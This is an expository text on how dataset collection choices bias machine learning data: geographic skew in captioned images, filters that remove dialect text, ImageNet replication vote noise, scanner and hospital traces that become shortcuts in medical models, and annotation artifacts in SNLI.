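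Cost is the main obstacle to commissioning pictures. GeoDE cost about $67,000, or $1.08 per picture, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection as large as ImageNet would cost about $15 million. A small commissioned set can still be useful alongside a large scraped one. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE pictures to existing training data, accuracy rose by 9.0 per cent on Dollar Street and by 20.9 per cent on GeoDE pictures held back for testing. The second figure probably overstates the benefit, because those test pictures came from the same app and followed the same instructions as the added training pictures. Dataset classification, in which a model predicts which dataset a picture comes from, can separate GeoDE from web-scraped photographs.

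### What captions show about newer datasets

The datasets behind current image generators contain hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, most with no reliable record of where they were taken. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred the country from the caption. They studied the English captions in three datasets, Re-LAION, DataComp1B and CC12M. For each of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, they sampled up to a million captions containing the word from each dataset. A language model picked out any place names, looked up similar names in a geographical database and assigned a country. Checking the database helps with names such as Cambridge, a city in both England and Massachusetts. Another program discarded pictures that did not show the thing named.

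The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 per cent of the pictures with a known country. Africa accounted for 3.8 per cent and South America for 1.8 per cent. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (rank correlation 0.82), but in Re-LAION it correlated only weakly with population.

A country with few mountains should have few pictures of them, so an equal number of pictures from each country would be a poor standard. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION with outside statistics, such as how many hotels or cars each country has. They counted a country as under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its share in the real world. On average, 33.8 per cent of countries were under-represented, and for houses 47.5 per cent were.

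Evening out the number of pictures per country would not be enough, because a country can have many pictures that are much alike. Re-LAION has more pictures for Norway than for Mexico, but the Norwegian ones vary less. Their captions mostly describe mountains, scenic views and bridges.

The main weakness of this method is that people often don't say where a picture comes from. Between 55 and 58 per cent of the captions in each dataset named no place. In Re-LAION, this was true of 83 per cent of the captions about kitchens but only 17 per cent of those about hotels. Somebody advertising a hotel has to say where it is, whereas an American photographing a kitchen at home has no reason to mention America. The captions that name a place are therefore a selected sample, so the true American share could be higher or lower than the estimate.

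Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, used a simpler method on five datasets, two of which Basu and colleagues had also studied. They matched captions and other text against a list of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. The United States came first in four of the datasets, with between 13.55 and 21.18 per cent of the located items. But in CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.24 per cent, just ahead of the United States. Basu and colleagues, who looked only at captions about their 20 things, had found that the United States and the United Kingdom ranked highest in the same dataset. Iceland has fewer than half a million people, so it seems possible that a quirk of the word matching produced its high share, but neither study settles the question.

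The numbers also depend on which pictures a researcher counts. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a search of another large dataset's captions for country names. The United States ranked first among pictures that showed a person, but only third among all pictures. The exact percentages in these audits are therefore not very reliable. The link with wealth is better supported, since Nayeem and Rafiei also found it, with an average correlation of 0.78 between a country's visibility and its share of world economic output.

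Collecting in more languages changes which countries appear. Among Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the US share fell from 20.0 per cent in English to 8.5 per cent in a mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still made up 53.5 per cent of the located items in that mixture. A protocol that required several languages and nothing else would leave much of the skew in place, especially if the team chose the languages of rich countries.

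### How text filters select

After gathering raw text, a team removes what it considers irrelevant, offensive or badly written. If this filtering discards one group's pages more often than other people's, that group will have a smaller share of the dataset than it had of the raw text.

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets to see which filters developers had used against harmful text. The simplest is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word. A toxicity classifier is a model trained to recognise abuse. A quality classifier is trained to distinguish "good" documents, often from Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and developers then discard pages that are too unlike the good ones. Some teams take only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit have linked to and approved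 of. Recent reports often disclose very little about filtering. Google's Gemini team wrote that they "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies", which does not tell outsiders what they removed.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. The blocklist that Google researchers had used for C4 removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. It matched sexual words most often, and pornographic actor was the occupation that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed most often among Western women. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more than women. One trained on Wikipedia removed 15.1 per cent of the mentions of Western men, and one trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 44.6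 per cent.

These quality classifiers were also poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia version kept more than 90 per cent of the sentences that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, compared with 85 per cent of all sentences. A team that relies on a quality filter for safety needs to check what the filter removes.

### Whose writing a blocklist removes

Counting the people mentioned on a page does not show who wrote it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) instead searched 12 language model training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. They used a program that estimates from a text's wording which variety it resembles.

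C4 exists both with and without its blocklist, which makes the blocklist's effect unusually easy to measure. The version without the blocklist has about 395 million documents, and the program classified 447,032 of them as African American Language. The filtered version has 365 million, with 280,604 in that group. By these counts, the blocklist removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those classified as African American Language.

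The program makes many mistakes, however. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of the documents it picked out, and even in the most accurate band they found features of the variety in only 44.7 per cent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Such lists therefore account for some of the 37 per cent loss, and the loss of real African American writing could be larger or smaller. A separate program that detects grammatical constructions gives some support to the result. Every construction it looked for became rarer after filtering, and the one that had been most common, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "he running", declined sharply.

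The blocklist did some of what its makers wanted, since the native speakers judged more of the unfiltered texts to be inappropriate for a language model or to reinforce stereotypes. Removing it would also bring back many texts that represent everyday speech badly. Nearly 15 per cent of the documents classified as African American Language in the unfiltered version overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, and some of the texts came from companies imitating the style in advertisements. But the native speakers agreed no better than chance on what counted as a stereotype, so a team would have trouble writing a rule to replace the blocklist.

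Deas and colleagues also tested 16 more recent filters, which use models rather than word lists. On texts from a large web collection, 13 of them gave African American Language lower average scores than White mainstream English. These averages don't show how many texts each filter would remove, because that depends on the cut-off score a team chooses. The texts in White mainstream English were also about 50% longer on average, which may have affected some of the scores.

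Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural African American conversation higher than tweets or lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so a crawl will find few for a filter to keep. For this reason, Deas and colleagues suspect that the source matters more than the filter. A less strict filter can keep more of what a crawl collects, but a team that wants everyday speech will have to get it elsewhere.

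### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

People often do the filtering for image datasets. ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures for each category from Flickr and other search engines, then showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker looked at a grid of candidates for a category, such as "throne", and selected the pictures that showed it. A picture entered the test set if a "convincing majority" of the workers who saw it had selected it.

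In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated this procedure to build a new test set. Researchers had by then been tuning their models on the same test pictures for almost a decade, and the team wanted to know whether the models had merely become good at those pictures. They collected new candidates from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals and with closely matched queries. They reused the original instructions and 48-picture grid layout, and had at least ten workers judge each picture.

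The team also had to decide how many of those workers had to accept a picture. It called the share who selected a picture for its category the *selection frequency*. A picture that all ten workers select has a frequency of 1 and is probably a clear example. One with a frequency of 0.6 may show a small object or an odd angle, or may be a doubtful case. To reproduce the original mixture of clear and unclear pictures, the researchers included some of the old test pictures in the grids and measured their frequencies too. For each of the 1,000 categories, they then drew ten new pictures with a similar spread of frequencies. If 40 per cent of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

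Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and that of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. When an answer counted as correct if any of a model's first five guesses was right, the best model lost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years. The team also recreated a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, in a similar way, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

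Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy on the new test, since with 10,000 pictures chance moves the result by about one point at most. Overfitting, in which models adapt to the particular test pictures, did not match the results either, because the newest models had had the most opportunity to adapt and should have lost the most. Instead, the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy equally remained possible, but the team thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder.

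To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, the researchers made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One used pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected pictures in each category. The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabeled pictures.

| Version | How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
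|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same spread of frequencies as the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | ten highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The three versions had the same source, categories and workers, but the models' average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first and the last, roughly the gap between the worst and best networks published in the years after AlexNet. Anyone could have defended any of the versions as a repetition of ImageNet's published procedure, because it required a "convincing majority" without giving a number. And since ImageNet's makers had never defined which photographs of a throne the dataset should represent, there was no target population for judging which of the three scores was right.

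### Noise in ten votes

The new test pictures proved harder than the old ones, even though the team had measured an average selection frequency of 0.73 for the matched new pictures and 0.71 for the old, which should have made the new ones at least as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in the small number of votes. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select a picture. The estimate for any one picture is as likely to be too high as too low, but choosing pictures by their estimates turns this random noise into a systematic error.

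Suppose, for example, that the raw pool from Flickr contains 100 clear pictures, which 90 per cent of people would select, and 900 unclear ones, which 60 per cent would. The chance of getting exactly nine votes out of ten is about 39 per cent for a clear picture and about 4 per cent for an unclear one. About 39 clear pictures and 36 unclear ones will therefore get nine votes. On average, only about 76 per cent of people would select a picture from this group.

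ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the unclear pictures, so suppose the old test set has 900 clear pictures and 100 unclear ones. About 349 clear and 4 unclear pictures will get nine votes, and their true frequency averages about 90 per cent. A researcher who matches new pictures to old ones with the same nine votes will therefore replace clear pictures with noticeably harder ones, even though the recorded frequencies are identical.

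Engstrom and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified case, in which two numbers, α and β, describe the spread of true frequencies in the raw pool. With *n* votes per picture, the finished set behaves like a mixture. A fraction

*n* / (*n* + α + β)

has the intended spread of frequencies, and the rest is like the raw pool. If α and β are both 2, ten votes give about 71 per cent of the intended set and forty votes about 91 per cent. More candidate pictures would not help, because the number of candidates does not appear in the formula.

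Checking the selected pictures against the votes used to select them cannot reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare this with flipping coins. If someone flips a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that come up heads every time, the kept coins will all look rigged, and only new flips will show that they are fair.

They therefore collected new votes, with 40 workers for each picture. The average frequency was now 85.2 per cent for the old pictures and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. Both figures were higher than before, partly because the team had screened its workers more strictly, but the old pictures now scored above the new ones instead of below them. The original votes gave similar evidence. When the researchers chose pictures with five of the votes and checked those pictures with the remaining votes, the first five overstated the frequency by 2 to 3 points.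 When they matched pictures using five votes instead of ten, the models' loss of accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

Finally, they estimated how the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40 votes reduced the drop in score from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still somewhat noisy, so they corrected for the noise with a statistical model and estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the original drop came from how the first team matched the pictures. The rest may come from other differences between the pictures or from overfitting.

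The first study's finding that models ranked in nearly the same order on both test sets survived the correction, so researchers who only wanted to know which model was better could have used either set. The size of the drop in scores is less reliable. By 2020 several other research groups were using the matched version under the name ImageNet-v2, and anyone who takes the lower scores on it as a measure of how badly models perform on new pictures will overstate the problem.

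ImageNet's makers documented their work unusually carefully, and Recht and colleagues tried hard to follow the same procedure. But the published procedure did not specify who could vote, how many votes each picture needed, or what share of them was enough. A protocol could specify all three in a few lines. It could also reserve some of the votes for checking the finished set, which would have revealed the mismatch before anyone tested a model on it.

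## Cameras, scanners and collection sites

Two hospitals can X-ray the same patient and get noticeably different pictures because their machines, settings and software differ. An *acquisition trace* is a detectable mark, unrelated to the content of interest, that the device, site or processing leaves in the data. It may be obvious, like a black border, or faint, like the pattern that file compression leaves in the pixels. Choosing sources and filters carefully does not prevent these traces, since every image comes from some device.

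Devices can also bias a dataset by losing information. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski give the example of dermatoscopes, the instruments doctors use to magnify skin. Some dermatoscopes show certain structures better than others do, and a poor one may miss the features that distinguish a malignant lesion from a harmless one, so a model cannot learn those features from its images. An acquisition trace instead adds information, which does little harm unless it correlates with the label.

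### How a trace becomes a shortcut

Suppose hospital A treats patients referred by doctors who suspect a disease, while hospital B screens the general public. Each supplies 1,000 images to a dataset, and the disease appears in 900 of A's images and 100 of B's. The hospitals also use different scanners, and A's images are slightly darker. A darker image in this dataset therefore probably shows the disease.

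Training adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible on the images it is given, and nothing in the procedure separates medical cues from accidental ones. A model that uses only darkness will label every image from A as diseased and every image from B as healthy.

| Source of images | Diseased | Healthy | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (dark) | 900 | 100 | all diseased | 900 of 1,000 |
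| Hospital B (light) | 100 | 900 | all healthy | 900 of 1,000 |
| New hospital (dark) | 500 | 500 | all diseased | 500 of 1,000 |

A model that labels dark images as ill and light images as healthy scores 90 per cent on the 2,000 images collected. It will also score about 90 per cent on a test set chosen at random from those images, because the test set has the same pattern. At a new hospital where half the patients are ill and all the images are dark, the model calls everyone ill and scores 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. If the new hospital's images were all light, the model would call everyone healthy and still score 50 per cent.

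The model may do this even if the images contain a real sign of the disease. Suppose the sign is present in 80 per cent of ill people and absent in 80 per cent of healthy ones. At hospital A, it will be absent in 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones, so "diseased" is the better guess even without it. At hospital B, "healthy" is the better guess even when the sign is present. The most accurate rule for this dataset therefore ignores the sign, although the sign alone would be right for 80 per cent of patients at the new hospital. Real networks may favour the trace even more strongly. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks preferred a simple cue to a more informative one that was harder to learn.

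If each hospital had supplied 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, darkness would not predict disease, and the model would have to use the medical sign. A team can measure how far it is from that position before it trains anything. Cramér's V is a number between 0, when site and label have no association, and 1, when each determines the other. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of diseased and healthy patients at one site, and *c* and *d* those at the other, then

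V = |*ad* − *bc*| / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

For the two hospitals this comes to 800,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.8.

### Frames, rulers and a white edge

Some dermatoscopes add a black frame to pictures of skin lesions, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski report that these frames are more common in images of malignant lesions. The frames also tend to appear with other marks, such as the ruler a doctor uses to measure the lesion. The survey also describes work by Bissoto and colleagues in which models trained on images with the lesion removed were about as accurate as models trained on the whole picture. The models trained without the lesion must have learned from something else in the image. Frames and rulers may not account for all of their accuracy, since the surrounding skin may be informative too.

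The same survey describes a mammography dataset in which the trace was much less obvious. Bobowicz and colleagues were training a model to diagnose breast cancer. Its accuracy was higher than they had expected, so they went back to the images and found strips of white pixels near the edges of some. The strips came from a misaligned collimator, the part of the machine that confines the X-ray beam. Radiologists often overlook such marks, but in this dataset the strips occurred only in images from cancer patients and raised the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

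A sensible sampling decision may have caused this. Because cancer is rarer than healthy tissue, the dataset drew its cancer images from a wider range of years, possibly including periods when the machine was out of adjustment. The survey gives this as a possible explanation, and the dates in the files do show the wider range. A rule that healthy images must come from the same years as the cancer images would have guarded against the problem. The team found it only because the score was suspiciously good, and might have missed it if the artifact had raised a poor model only to the accuracy they expected.

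Studies of chest X-rays made the problem widely known. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from several American hospital systems with very different rates of the disease. The networks often did worse at hospitals that had not supplied training images, and a network could identify which hospital system an image came from almost without error. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected people from another, so the source of an image indicated whether the patient was infected. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) showed that models trained this way lost much of their accuracy at other hospitals and relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the images.

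### Pathology models and the hospital's signature

Those chest X-ray models are now old, and most were trained on images from a few hospitals. Newer medical models learn from far larger and more varied collections, which might make them less dependent on any one site. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, where a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique, staining, scanner hardware and laboratory procedure as sources of difference between medical centres.

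A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on a great many scans of tissue slides, usually without diagnoses. It turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar images similar representations. Other teams then train small classifiers on these representations for particular tasks. If the representations contain information about which hospital an image came from, every one of those classifiers can use it as a shortcut.

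In early 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres, with the same number of slides for every available combination of the two. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and calculated

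robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

A value below 1 means images lie closer together by hospital than by disease. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score mentioned was 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier could use that model's representation to identify the hospital 99.3 per cent of the time and the cancer type 83.0 per cent of the time.

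That comparison is a little unfair, because even a good model may be unable to identify the organ from some patches of ordinary tissue. It also shows only that the hospital can be identified, and a classifier might not use that information. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. De Jong and colleagues took patches that their classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If centres made no difference, a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did.

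*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 20 models, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 centres, and revised the index. The index now counts only neighbours that match a patch in either biology or centre, but not both, and gives the share that match in biology. A perfect model would score 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to do better (correlation 0.692). According to a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the hospital could be identified with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. The statement also describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

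Some of these researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses the benchmark to promote its own pathology model, so independent confirmation is useful. A group in Valencia provided it in September 2026 with *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026), which in effect repeated the two-hospital example with real slides. The group used four datasets of skin, breast and lung tissue, each reduced to two centres and two diagnoses. They selected training slides so that Cramér's V between centre and diagnosis rose from 0 to 1 in five steps, keeping the number of slides constant. V was always 0 in the test slides, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the association in the training data.

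Accuracy generally fell as the association grew, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. Carretero and colleagues summarised each model by its average accuracy over the whole range of V, on a scale where guessing scores 50. With the same method for combining patches into a diagnosis, the best of six models, CONCH, averaged 85.0 across the datasets and the worst, KAIKO, averaged 67.3. This average reflects general accuracy as well as resistance to the shortcut, so KAIKO's low score may partly be due to weaker performance even when centre and diagnosis were unrelated. CONCH and another model, KEEP, which were trained on text as well as images, had the representations least organised by centre. BIFOLD reports a similar advantage for models trained with text.

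### Removing a trace afterwards

The Valencia group also tried to remove the hospital's signature with ComBat, a widely used statistical correction. ComBat estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the numbers in the representation, then reverses the change. The summary score improved in only 14 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset and fell in the other 34. Over all 48, it fell by an average of 0.63 points.

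The two-hospital example suggests why such corrections are difficult. Images from hospital A differ from B's partly because of the scanner and partly because nine-tenths of A's patients are ill. Subtracting the average difference between the hospitals therefore removes some of the visible effects of disease along with those of the scanner. A correction can try to account for the diagnoses, but if all of A's patients were ill and all of B's were healthy, no calculation on those images could separate the effects of disease from those of the scanner.

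Researchers can separate them by using images of the same tissue from several devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public dataset of neighbouring tissue slices stained in 13 ways and each scanned on seven scanners. Its method retrains a small part of a foundation model to give the same spot of tissue a similar representation whatever the scanner and stain. The revised robustness index rose for all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. Accuracy on most other tasks held steady or improved, though several models' confidence estimates became less reliable.

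These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Even so, no model reached 1, and the method requires many scans of the same tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also cites an experiment in which identical slides went through different scanners. The models ranked patients about equally well on each scanner, but the probabilities they gave changed. If a hospital treats everyone above 50 per cent, the choice of scanner could determine whether a patient is treated, even though scanner and diagnosis were not correlated in the training data.

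### Camera traces in everyday photographs

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of how they were taken and processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 vision encoders, general-purpose models that turn pictures into representations for other programs to use. They tested whether a simple classifier could recover this information from the representations alone.

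To test processing, the researchers altered pictures themselves, saving them with one of six JPEG compression settings, sharpening them to one of three degrees, or resizing them in one of three ways. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time for compression and 33 per cent for the other two. With the best encoders, which had learned from pictures paired with captions, as CLIP does, the classifier identified the setting more than 80 per cent of the time for all three.

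Camera settings were harder to test because a picture's content can reveal them. Photographers use long lenses for distant birds, for example, so a model could guess the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95 per cent of each picture, which left the encoders unable to recognise the subject, and put no photographer's work in both the training and the test sets. From the remaining border, the classifier identified which of nine manufacturers had made the camera more than 20 per cent of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 per cent with some, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The camera trace is therefore real but much weaker than the compression trace.

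To test whether traces interfere with recognition, the researchers classified each test picture by the most common label among its nearest neighbours and varied the compression settings. In one arrangement, pictures in the correct category had the same setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the other, the wrong categories shared its setting instead. Accuracy differed considerably between the two arrangements for some encoders, most of all the caption-trained ones. When the researchers assigned settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Varied cameras and file formats are therefore not a problem in themselves, provided the variation is unrelated to the categories.

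They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo, an encoder had to pick out the other photo of the same subject from a large set. An encoder that almost always succeeded when the incorrect options came from the other type of camera could fall below 85 per cent when they came from the same type as the given photo. It sometimes ranked a photo of a different subject from the same type of camera above the matching photo from the other type.

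Self-supervised encoders, such as the DINO family, were the least affected. They learn without labels or captions, usually by matching altered copies of the same picture, and alterations such as blurring and colour changes can remove faint traces. When Ramos and colleagues added such alterations to the training of a caption-based model, it retained much less information about processing and somewhat less about the camera. Alterations do not explain all of the difference, because the SigLIP models, which were trained on captions without heavy alterations, retained relatively little information about compression.

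### Why the encoders learn the camera

A year later, Stojnić and colleagues proposed a cause in the training data. Pictures of a given subject tend to come from similar equipment and be processed with similar software, so recognising the equipment helps a model predict labels or captions. In a large set of captioned web images, they found that football pictures were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. Self-supervised models do not predict labels or captions, so the association helps them less.

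The researchers tested this by deliberately linking compression to category. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then trained networks on versions of the dataset in which the share of each category's pictures with its assigned setting ranged from none to all. The remaining pictures got random settings. When compression and category were unrelated, the trained network's representation contained almost no information about compression. As the link grew stronger, the representation contained more, and accuracy fell on the ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures that the researchers had compressed according to the same scheme. A developer who tested only on data collected like the training data would have seen an improvement.

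The networks also became better at revealing resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although only compression had coincided with the categories. They had apparently learned to pick up faint pixel patterns in general. Removing one known trace may therefore weaken others too, as Stojnić and colleagues found when they trained a correction on compression alone.

The artificial associations were far stronger than natural ones. Cramér's V between compression and category was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, and networks trained on the larger one were consistently more sensitive to traces. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. For a standard network trained on the unaltered ImageNet, switching which pictures shared the test picture's compression changed accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Adding blur, colour changes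 and greyscale conversion during training reduced this to 1.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. In everyday photographs, the problem looks modest on average and much smaller than in the medical datasets where a site supplies mostly one diagnosis.

Networks can learn traces of image processing even from generated images. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression. Its representation still revealed compression and resizing about as well as that of a network trained on real photographs. The researchers suspect that the generator reproduces traces found in its own training images.

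### A change of mapping method in Delhi

Data other than images can also carry traces of how they were acquired. The police in Delhi built a system to predict where crime would occur, which required a map of the city and its incidents. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Marda and Narayan that found the mapping methods were inconsistent during the tool's development because the police department's licence for the mapping software ArcGIS had expired.

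They do not say how much this changed the predictions, but it could have affected them. Suppose the old method placed each incident at its street address and the new one placed it at the nearest landmark. Crime would appear to move towards landmarks on the day of the change, and a model would treat the move as real. If some districts adopted the new method first, those districts would seem to have a different pattern of crime. Recording the method and date beside each entry would let an analyst check for such a jump.

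### What to fix and what to record

A protocol can reduce these problems by fixing some conditions in advance and recording the rest for every item. Whether to use one device or several depends on where people will use the model. In either case, the records need to cover at least the following.

| Item | What the protocol should fix or record | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Device | make, model, individual machine and attachments | black frames that appear mostly with malignant lesions |
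| Settings | exposure, focus, magnification and automatic corrections | one category photographed mostly with a long lens |
| Operator | who took the measurement and any aids they used | rulers that one doctor uses only for suspicious lesions |
| Date | date of capture, calibration and repair | a misaligned part in the years that supplied the cancer cases |
| Site | institution, department and laboratory | one hospital supplying most of the diseased patients |
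| Processing | staining, scanning, resizing, compression and software version | a new mapping method after a licence expires |

The records have to be attached to individual items. If a paper says only that its images came from three scanners, a reader can't calculate Cramér's V, which requires knowing which scanner produced each image. The records also have to make it possible to separate the effects of different causes. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with tissue from more than 140 institutions, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code always predicts the cancer. To compare the influence of institution and cancer type, De Jong and colleagues had to choose centres that had each contributed several cancer types.

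The best time to compare the records with the labels is early in collection. If 180 of the first 200 patients from hospital A are ill, the team can still ask A for healthy patients or look for ill ones at hospital B. After collection ends, the team can only discard images or attempt the kind of correction that had little effect in Valencia.

Digital cameras write their settings into the image file as Exif tags, but Ramos and colleagues found that most image datasets do not include these tags, and had to collect 356,459 tagged photographs from Flickr for their own tests. The camera also leaves traces in the pixels, so a model can still learn to recognise it after the tags are deleted, while people checking the dataset can no longer tell. There can be good reasons to delete such information from medical images, since an exact date or a machine's serial number may help to identify a patient.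 A team could replace these with the year and an arbitrary code for each machine, which would still show whether most of the images of diseased patients came from one scanner.

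## Recruiting contributors and writing their instructions

People also influence data, especially when they write it themselves. A team that needs material nobody has published, such as questions about a passage, often pays people on Mechanical Turk or a similar site to produce it. These workers create the items, whereas ImageNet's workers only judged existing photographs. The team chooses who can take part, what they earn, and which instructions and examples they read, and each choice can affect what they write.

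### Sentences that gave away their labels

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of working out whether one sentence follows from another. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 sentence pairs. To make it, workers read the caption of a Flickr photograph and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the caption (labelled "entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral") and one definitely not true ("contradiction"). A model receives a caption and one of the written sentences, and has to predict the label.

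The correct label depends on both sentences. "A man is asleep" contradicts a caption about a man running but follows from one about a man napping on a bench. Without the caption, a model should do little better than always naming the most common label, which is right 34.3 per cent of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the written sentences alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it got 67.0 per cent right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0 per cent with a neural network. A model would score about 67 per cent if it could tell the label from the written sentence alone half the time and guessed at random among the three labels otherwise (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3).

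Gururangan and colleagues then looked for the words most strongly associated with each label. They also found the example in SNLI's instructions to workers, which was based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Sentence requested | Giveaway words | How workers probably wrote it | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitely true | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | made the caption less specific | "There are animals outdoors." |
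| might be true | tall, sad, first, favorite | added a detail or a motive | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| definitely not true | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | denied the caption or replaced the activity | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

Workers had to write three sentences for every caption, and reusing a formula saved time. Flickr captions mostly describe people or animals doing something, so a sentence about sleeping contradicts nearly all of them. In the sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, "sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88 per cent of them in contradictions, and all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions. "Cat" also signalled a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Sentence length helped predict the label too, since true sentences tended to be short and neutral ones long. Some workers had written true sentences by deleting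 words from the caption. In 8.8 per cent of the true sentences, every word appeared in the caption, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others.

Nothing in the task discouraged these formulas. Each sentence correctly answered the request, so a reviewer checking items one at a time would have accepted it. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example about the dogs encouraged some of the formulas, but they had no version of SNLI collected without that example for comparison.

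Using more varied texts reduced the problem but did not remove it. MultiNLI, a later dataset collected with a similar procedure, used fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. The simple classifier still scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on MultiNLI's two test sets, where always guessing the most common label would score about 35 per cent.

Poliak and colleagues also compared datasets made in different ways. In five of them, people had only labeled sentence pairs that a program had assembled. The team's network did no better than always guessing the most common label on three of these, and beat that baseline by 5 to 7 percentage points on the other two. It beat the baseline by about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, where people wrote sentences. Having people label sentences therefore seems safer than having them write sentences, though the datasets also differed in size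 and subject. It is not a complete remedy, because the network also beat the baseline by 21 points on a dataset that a program had built from existing annotations. Some of that gain came from ordinary knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

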